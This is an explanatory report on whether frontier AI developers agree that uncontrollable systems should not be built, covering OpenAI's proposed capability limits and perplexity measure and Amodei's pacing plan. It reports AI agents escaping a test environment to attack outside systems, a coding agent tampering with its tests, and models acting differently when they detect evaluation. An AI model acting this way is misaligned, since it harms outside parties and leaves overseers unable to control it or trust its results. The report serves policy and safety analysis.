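# Whether AI developers agree that systems they cannot control should not be built

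## What it would mean for developers to share a position

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of the people who run those companies have warned about the dangers of their work since at least 2023. In 2026 some of them went further and said that nobody should build a system that escapes human control. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over its own future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A frontier lab is a company whose models are among the most capable of their time. On the same day Dario Amodei, the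 chief executive of Anthropic, asked for binding law. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact under which humans always control AI, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*.

These statements sound alike, but whether the people who made them agree depends on what they mean by a few words that the field uses loosely, and on how much each is promising.

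### The terms

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint list of research priorities, uses similar wording. This definition covers two scenarios. In the first, AI systems actively undermine the measures that contain them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) taking over the entire internet and holding it through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He worried that this could become possible within six to twelve months. In the second, people lose control without any attack. For example, a government might let AI systems run its budget, then its power grid, then its courts, until no official understands the decisions well enough to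 resume making them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a different definition, under which loss of control requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose people could stop a runaway system only by switching off most of the world's data centres. They would have a clear way to regain control, but it would be extremely expensive, so the case would count as loss of control under the report's definition but arguably not under the Singapore one.

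Much writing on the subject never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to shape the world as people want, and argues that writers often assume the first leads to the second without showing how. Company statements describe both kinds of loss. Amodei's botnet is an example of the first, while Altman and Brockman wrote about humanity's control over its future, which people could lose even if every off-switch still worked.

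Experts also disagree about how likely and how severe loss of control would be. According to the safety report, it would require AI systems that can undermine human control, that tend to use that ability harmfully, and that are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. The evidence in the Singapore document concerns abilities that could contribute to loss of control. Some systems have used limited versions of these abilities in certain scenarios, but the evidence does not show that current systems could bring about full loss of control.

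Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. A single system that could outdo the best specialists at designing a drug, drafting a treaty and running a company would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it does only one thing. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the earlier edition of the same document, used a slightly stricter standard, "any cognitive work", and distinguished superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most such work about as well as people do. But a system need not be superintelligent to escape control. Amodei's swarm would need to be very good at hacking and not much else, so a promise that covers only superintelligence would not apply to it.

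Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests, but the developer wanted only the repair. Song and colleagues used "control" to mean monitoring a finished system and stepping in where needed. A developer might therefore succeed at alignment and still fail at control. Altman and Brockman made this point themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote them as saying that even "perfectly aligned AI" may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding".

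Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model might design and run the training experiments for its successor and keep what works, and the successor would then do the same job faster. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Martin went further in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, arguing that once models are more capable than the people who train them, people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. That does not seem to follow, since programmers can still switch off a chess program that beats them. Amodei's concern about speed does not depend on Martin's claim.

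### Whose position it is

In this report, a developer is anyone who builds advanced AI models. That includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, their Chinese counterparts, and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and the developer cannot then recall. A company does not hold opinions the way a person does, and the people around it want different things.

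People within a developer can disagree, so a company like Anthropic may not have a single position to share. Leaders can stop a training run, but they also answer to investors. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars (Altman has said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering). Staff see the unreleased models up close but cannot stop much on their own. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at both companies believe the strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei, however, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

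Academic researchers are a third case. Most have no frontier model to hold back, so they give up little by saying that nobody should build a dangerous one. They also have less to lose commercially, whether they admit the danger or deny it. A count that adds their signatures to those of chief executives is therefore a very poor measure of whether developers agree.

Joint documents make it harder to tell developers' positions from their employees' views. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI contributed to the 2025 Singapore document, as did professors from Berkeley and Tsinghua. All of them did so "in their individual capacities", so a Meta researcher's name on the list does not commit Meta to anything. The same applies to the 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other companies who signed a joint statement in July 2026. Signatures also stay with people who change jobs.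 Mustafa Suleyman, who signed a 2023 warning as head of the start-up Inflection AI, now leads AI at Microsoft.

### Four claims that people run together

When a company leader says that AI must stay under human control, a listener can hear any of the following.

1. Loss of control is a serious risk.
2. Nobody should build a system that people cannot control.
3. My company would stop even if others did not.
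4. The law should bind everyone.

The list runs roughly from the least demanding claim to the most demanding. Admitting a serious risk does not commit a company to any particular action. The principle that nobody should build an uncontrollable system rules out a given system only once someone has decided that it is uncontrollable, and the principle does not specify who decides. Altman and Brockman's post has the same gap. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase, but Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

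A promise to stop alone is different, because it concerns what one company will do and rivals may profit from it. A leader can support a law without making that promise, and some probably want a law precisely because they do not expect to stop by themselves. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", Amodei wrote in November. Hassabis had asked in July 2026 for a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and for companies to coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light, as Semafor reported. Proposed laws vary greatly in strength, up to the prohibition on superintelligence that signatories of an October 2025 statement demanded until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it. Asking for regulation is not always a sacrifice, either. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's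 plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot.

The most common confusion is between accepting the principle and promising to stop alone, but a reasonable person can do the first without the second. For example, the head of an AI company might believe that nobody should build a system people cannot control. Her engineers tell her that the next model might be one. A rival three months behind is less careful and will not stop. If she halts, the rival will train a similar model anyway, and she will lose her influence over how it goes. She would readily sign a binding agreement that also stopped her rival, but without one she keeps training. This is consistent, because the principle concerns what everyone should do, while her decision concerns what to do when someone else will not follow it.

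But her reasoning depends on her being unsure whether the model can be controlled. If she knew it would be uncontrollable, getting there first would gain her nothing, because an uncontrolled system is just as dangerous when a careful developer builds it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar argument in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that nobody "wins" by developing a very powerful system that may be uncontrollable. To keep going, she has to believe that her version has a decent chance of staying under control and that her rival's has a worse one, as competitors tend to believe about each other.

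Martin thinks the leading American companies are in roughly her position, a prisoner's dilemma in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. An answer Demis Hassabis gave at Davos in January 2026 fits this view. When an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause on bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing, he said "I think so", according to a Robert Wright newsletter excerpted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). His answer doesn't show what he would do if the others were unwilling.

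Amodei has come closer to promising that Anthropic would stop alone. He wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a conditional commitment, a promise not to build or release a system if a stated condition holds. The condition here is that Anthropic stops believing AI can be built safely at all, and bad test results on one model might not meet it.

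### Two texts from 2023

People were already treating the claims as one in the spring of 2023, when two public texts appeared about ten weeks apart. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed it.

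Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed too. Fortune (2023) reported that two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed. Support was thin among staff at the larger developers. When the list had 1,125 names, The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers and one Google developer on it, and nobody from OpenAI. The total later reached 31,810, though that count is somewhat uncertain because the institute admitted that pranksters had added false names early on. It vouched for the names at the top.

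The letter clearly supports the claim that loss of control is a serious risk. It also supports something a little stricter than the principle against uncontrollable systems, because it says powerful AI should be developed "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. The letter calls for a verifiable pause that includes "all key actors", rather than for any company to stop alone. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. In the longer term, it calls for regulators with real powers. The institute guessed that company leaders would privately like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. Amodei, for one, still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about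 alignment, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The other text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who led the biggest developers, as well as Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. No leader from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023),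 and neither did Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who had shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio.

The web page sorts these people into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It groups Hassabis and Amodei with the professors and Altman with a congressman, so the categories don't reliably show who was speaking as a developer.

The list of signatories was broad partly because signing the statement required agreeing to so little. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement did not explain what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do so. It supports only the claim of serious risk, and only loosely, because a person could sign out of fear that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen, without expecting any system to escape control. The 2023 signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei therefore do not prove that they had agreed not to build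 uncontrollable systems.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment during a security test and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

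Company leaders and commentators have since cited the episode, though not always to mean the same thing. Martin wrote that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". That is fair in everyday language, but the Singapore definition requires that people have no clear way to regain control. The episode does not meet it, since OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and announced tighter protections. Amodei granted that the economic damage was minimal and that nobody was harmed, but he was alarmed because he believed a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could do catastrophic damage. He added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and that every frontier company ought to act as if the July attack had happened to it.

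## The view that superintelligence beyond human control should never be built

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) is the fullest statement of this view by a developer. In the post, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks, and did not argue against superintelligence itself.

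In effect, they rank superintelligence under human control first, no superintelligence second, and superintelligence outside human control last. Not everyone would put the last two in that order. Someone who expected superintelligence to cure most diseases might accept some risk of losing control of it to get those cures.

It is hard to tell how much risk Altman and Brockman would accept. They wrote about building superintelligence "in a way that surrenders" control, as though a developer would know beforehand that it was doing so, when it could only estimate the chance. If OpenAI's engineers put the chance of losing control of their next model at 2%, the company could probably train it without breaking its word. Whether the same holds at 10% is unclear from the wording.

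The idea of a limit predated the post by some weeks. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described an emerging push to consider limits on how smart a model can be, which people were debating in early October at The Curve, an annual conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. In early November Altman insisted that people must keep control of AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. On 18 November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He said he and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, as EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* recounts. Both men signed the post on 30 November.

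### Why alignment might not be enough

Altman and Brockman's main argument is that even if researchers solve alignment completely, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The reasoning behind this view is probably something like this. To control a system, people have to notice when it does something they do not want and be able to change it. Noticing requires some understanding of what the system is doing and why. The further the system's abilities exceed people's, the less they understand of what it does, so they notice less. Alignment does not help with this, because it determines what the system aims for without making people better at checking what it does.

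A city might ask an aligned superintelligence to redesign its water supply and receive a plan that its engineers mostly cannot follow. They could still refuse it, but they could not tell a good plan from one with a serious flaw, so a refusal would be a guess. If the earlier plans had all worked, refusing would also get harder to justify each time. After a few years, the engineers would approve every plan. The water would be clean and nobody would have been harmed, but it would be odd to say that the engineers controlled the water supply.

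One objection is that people often control things they do not understand. A minister without medical training can run a health service by asking doctors, but with a superintelligence there might be no person to ask. A better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that AI solved in November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) counts the proof among the events behind the latest fears. Mathematicians can trust the proof without following all of it because a computer checked every step. This works because mathematics has exact rules for what makes a step valid, but nobody has a checker like that for a water supply, let alone for foreign policy.

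A harder objection to answer is that the argument comes close to contradicting itself. A perfectly aligned system does what its developers intend, so if they intend to stay in control, it should explain itself, wait for approval and accept correction. A system beyond their control would then not be perfectly aligned. Altman and Brockman could reply that the developers would stay in control only as long as the system let them. The developers would have no independent way to confirm that the alignment had worked, and an explanation simple enough for them to follow might leave out something important. That reply seems right, but it changes the argument to one about alignment that people cannot verify, which is a more realistic worry than perfect alignment.

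If the argument holds, limits should apply to the gap between an AI system's capabilities and people's ability to oversee it. A system too capable for people to oversee in 2027 might be acceptable in 2040 if they had much better tools for inspecting it by then.

### The two principles

This is roughly what the post proposes. Its first principle calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). The second would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. According to Landymore, Altman explained on X that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow and confidence in safety measures increases.

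Downes, who writes about learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point for now, since nobody has put a number on any of the limits. But a limit can be raised over time and still be binding. Aviation regulators let twin-engine airliners fly further from the nearest airport as their engines proved reliable, and airlines still had to stay within the permitted distance. Airlines do not certify their own engines, though. If each AI company judges its own safeguards, pressure to launch the next model could easily make the company more confident in them.

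For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes a test of monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably track what a model is doing as it becomes more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had outlined a similar scheme on 22 November, in which companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), which summarises his essay in Chinese, gives the example of a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

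Monitoring is a sensible place to start because it is the nearest thing to understanding that anyone can test. But it is weaker than understanding. For example, a bank can record every trade an algorithm makes and still not know why it made them. The test may also become less reliable over time, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. According to 杨, Pachocki expects models to become steadily more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained.

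Pachocki wants limits soon because AI has begun to contribute ideas for the algorithms used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He thinks this could set off an avalanche of breakthroughs as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI chose perplexity as the measure for the threshold. Altman and Brockman called it their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations.

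During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen before. For a test text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

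Suppose the test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

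Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call cross-entropy loss or just loss. It is 1.39 for the weaker model in the example and 0.69 for the better one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent, since each can be calculated from the other.

OpenAI has privately tracked its models' perplexity since at least 2019. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that, from GPT-3.5 onwards, OpenAI has tested them on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The table combines the scores that The Rupture Brief and 杨 reported. The two middle columns convert these scores, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

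| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Reason effectively through a chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Transform work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solve mathematical problems that had long been open |
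| 0.68 to 0.70 (projected) | About 2.0 | About 50% | Unknown; Pachocki expects abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, the kind of average the formula uses. It rose surprisingly little, by about ten percentage points, between a chatbot that was mostly good for conversation and a system that solves open problems in mathematics.

### Whether predicting text tracks danger

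The argument for perplexity is that a model needs to know a lot to predict some text well. Predicting the next token of a common sentence takes little more than grammar, but predicting the next line of a difficult program requires working out what the program does, and predicting the last line of a proof more or less requires following the proof. Pachocki argues that most other techniques are ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from this one process. If so, falling perplexity is an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

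It also has practical advantages. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Pachocki considers ordinary benchmarks open to interpretation and easy to game. Limits on computing power, a more familiar proposal, don't account for improvements that let a developer train a better model on the same hardware. For this reason, an employee of the AI evaluator METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity a much better measure than computing power. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around". The blogger thezvi collected both reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and largely agreed, but warned that perplexity "only measures pretraining".

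That is a serious weakness, because after pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs and can greatly improve it without changing its perplexity score. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the example of GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The two models have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, The Rupture Brief reported.

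Thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it would have barely held back GPT-5.2.

Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not show up in the score. He could still say that o1's abilities were latent in a model like GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning drew them out. Kaplan's figures do not refute this, but they make perplexity much less useful as a safety limit, because a developer could stay under the limit for years while finding better ways to draw abilities out. Kaplan argued that if an agreement caps pretraining alone, companies will scale up reinforcement learning instead, and "that may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can learn to get them in ways its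 developer never wanted, as with the coding agent that tampers with its tests.

There are other problems with the number itself:

- **Different test texts.** Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI and 0.76 at Anthropic do not mean the same thing.
- **Different tokens.** If one company's software cuts text into tokens twice as long as another's, there are half as many tokens to average over, and the loss per token doubles for the same quality of prediction.
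- **An unknown floor.** Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer happens to give a variable. Nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes about a sixth. Pachocki himself warned that small improvements near the floor could bring large jumps in intelligence.
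- **Little data.** OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

Even a perfect measure of prediction would miss much of what makes a system dangerous. Of the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, perplexity is relevant only to the first, a system's ability to undermine human control. Two models with the same score could deceive their users at very different rates. The score also does not compare a model with people, although OpenAI wants its limits to be relative to people. Someone would have to decide which score is too far ahead, with little evidence to guide them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

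Perplexity therefore seems more useful as a warning sign than as the limit itself. A sudden fall within one company's series of models would be a good reason to test the newest one more thoroughly, even though scores cannot be compared between companies. Anthropic seems to want something similar. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's release as a step towards a common measure, but Anthropic prefers to compare progress on several measures at once, as Newsroom America reported.

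### What the post leaves open

According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They did not describe how society would decide this, and Faisal found no timetable in the post. Pachocki has since become more insistent. In an interview that MIT Technology Review ran on 7 December, he said that the industry "must establish a stopping point", The Rupture Brief reported.

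The gap in verification matters more, because only OpenAI can see the code that produces the scores. Outsiders would have to take the company's word that a model was at 0.76, and under a shared limit each company would be measuring its own models. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI text names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside the companies.

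The post also sets no penalty for a company that crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. Faisal points out that Altman and Brockman do not mention government involvement, so it is unclear who could impose one. Rival companies could perhaps stop cooperating with the offender, but by then it would have the most capable model. Altman and Brockman argue that standards must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but they do not explain what would make a careless company accept those standards.

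### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023

OpenAI's leaders had answered some of these questions more fully three and a half years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023). Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that AI could exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. They suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily as a first step.

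The 2023 text also proposed a limit, in which the leading companies could agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year. This would give people time to adapt, but AI could eventually reach any level, whether or not anyone could still oversee it. The 2026 limit would stop progress at a given level until safeguards caught up. It is stricter in principle, though the 2023 text was much more specific about who would enforce the rules.

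The biggest change is in how OpenAI's leaders write about not building superintelligence at all. In 2023 they argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". They reasoned that because the benefits were so large, the cost was falling every year and the number of developers was growing, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. "So we have to get it right," they concluded. By 2026 Altman and Brockman were writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

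The two statements are compatible, because the 2023 passage is about whether the world could prevent superintelligence and the 2026 sentence is about what OpenAI would do. But if the earlier passage is still true, OpenAI could keep its promise and humanity could still lose control to a system that somebody else built. This is presumably why Altman and Brockman asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. According to Newsroom America, Pachocki has said that a company that slows down alone risks handing the technology's future to whoever does not.

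### What other leaders have said

Hassabis came closest to endorsing the principle on the day the post appeared, when he backed the call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI always under human control. VandeHei and Allen reported that Hassabis, who is also chief scientist of Google's parent company Alphabet, said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". "Balance" is a slightly odd word for a principle that is supposed to hold always. The pact would apply to all AI, whereas OpenAI's commitment covers only superintelligence. But Hassabis was supporting a rule for everyone, and he did not promise that Google DeepMind would leave anything unbuilt if governments failed to agree on one.

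Suleyman has focused more on what superintelligence should be for. When Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under him in November 2025, he said it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. This describes an aligned system. By Altman and Brockman's argument, a system could serve people faithfully and still be beyond their control, so Suleyman's phrase does not amount to their commitment. He later told Axios, around the time of the OpenAI post, that "there is no path forward without regulation".

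The table sets these statements beside those of the other leaders.

| Developer | Leader | Statement | Date | Equivalent to OpenAI's commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | "We would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control | 30 November 2026 | This is the commitment itself |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely | 30 November 2026 | Close, but with a different condition |
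| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Endorsed a global pact under which humans always control AI | 30 November 2026 | No; he supports the principle but made no promise for his company |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | "Humanist superintelligence" in the service of people | November 2025 | No |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | "There is no path forward without regulation" | Around 30 November 2026 | No |
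| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None in VandeHei and Allen's account | – | None recorded |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Backed the direction of Amodei's first essay on pacing | September 2026 | No |

The judgements in the last column apply only to the statements listed, and Suleyman, Zuckerberg or Musk may have gone further elsewhere. VandeHei and Allen wrote that "all the top labs" spoke out within hours of each other on 30 November, but they quoted nobody from Meta or xAI. Meta is certainly interested in the technology. Outlook Business noted that the company had renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence.

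## The view that control is achievable if development slows

Dario Amodei shares many of Altman and Brockman's fears, but he is more confident that developers can build very capable systems and control them. In two essays from September and November 2026, he argued that developers mainly lack time. He mostly wants to limit how fast AI improves, whereas OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

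### Risk that depends on choices

Amodei wrote in November that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. He rejected the view, held by some people, that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", though never zero.

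Suppose a careful developer would have a 1% chance of losing control of a model, and a careless one would have a 20% chance. An outsider who doesn't know which of them will build it might estimate the risk at about 10%. In Amodei's view, that estimate is largely a guess about who will build the model and how, so people should try to lower the risk before using the estimate to decide whether anyone should build the model.

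Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are very large, and he believes developers can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that forecast is right, many people would die during a long delay whom AI could have saved.

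Anthropic promises to stop only if Amodei loses his belief that safe AI is possible, and it would then stop even though authoritarian states might carry on. But the promise does not specify what would change his mind, and he would be judging this as head of a company whose business depends on the answer. Stopping might also achieve little. Downes quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing.

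### Why slow down now but not in 2023

Amodei calls his proposal pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Companies would continue training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

He judges any slowdown by what researchers would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

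He also thinks the need became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when recursive self-improvement began to speed up progress and OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems.

One weakness in this argument is that legislators need time as well as researchers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition. A slowdown in 2023 might have taught researchers little, but it would have given legislators more time. He argued in June that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have targeted the wrong dangers, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. That is a fair point about detailed safety rules, but it is less convincing about basic institutions, such as a trained body of inspectors, which a government could have set up without knowing exactly what they would find.

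Amodei's demands have grown quickly. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. In June 2026 Amodei wanted regulation modelled on aviation's, with mandatory testing and government power to block a model's release. He said tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. Three months later he asked the whole industry to slow down.

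### From evaluators to a global agreement

The September essay set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

Amodei's starting point is embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of its models and of the processes that produce them. Assessing the processes is important because a finished model's test results can hide earlier failures. A company might announce that a model had passed a test for deception, and only someone on the inside would know that three earlier versions had failed and that the company had kept retraining until one passed.

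Amodei conceded that publishing more documents would not solve this. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR, which will publish its findings.

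The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This is difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that governments would have to help.

Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping their export controls. The main difficulty is verification, because each side would need a way to know that the other was not secretly training a more powerful model. In November Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would be a much smaller step than an agreement on the pace of development.

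### Five principles for a law

The November essay turned part of this plan into an outline for American legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains in a summary of the five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time a frontier model starts training or goes into internal use, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
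2. The government or licensed outside testers would test and audit models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not improved to match.

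The rules on training and internal use go well beyond the June proposal. They matter because a model can do harm before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

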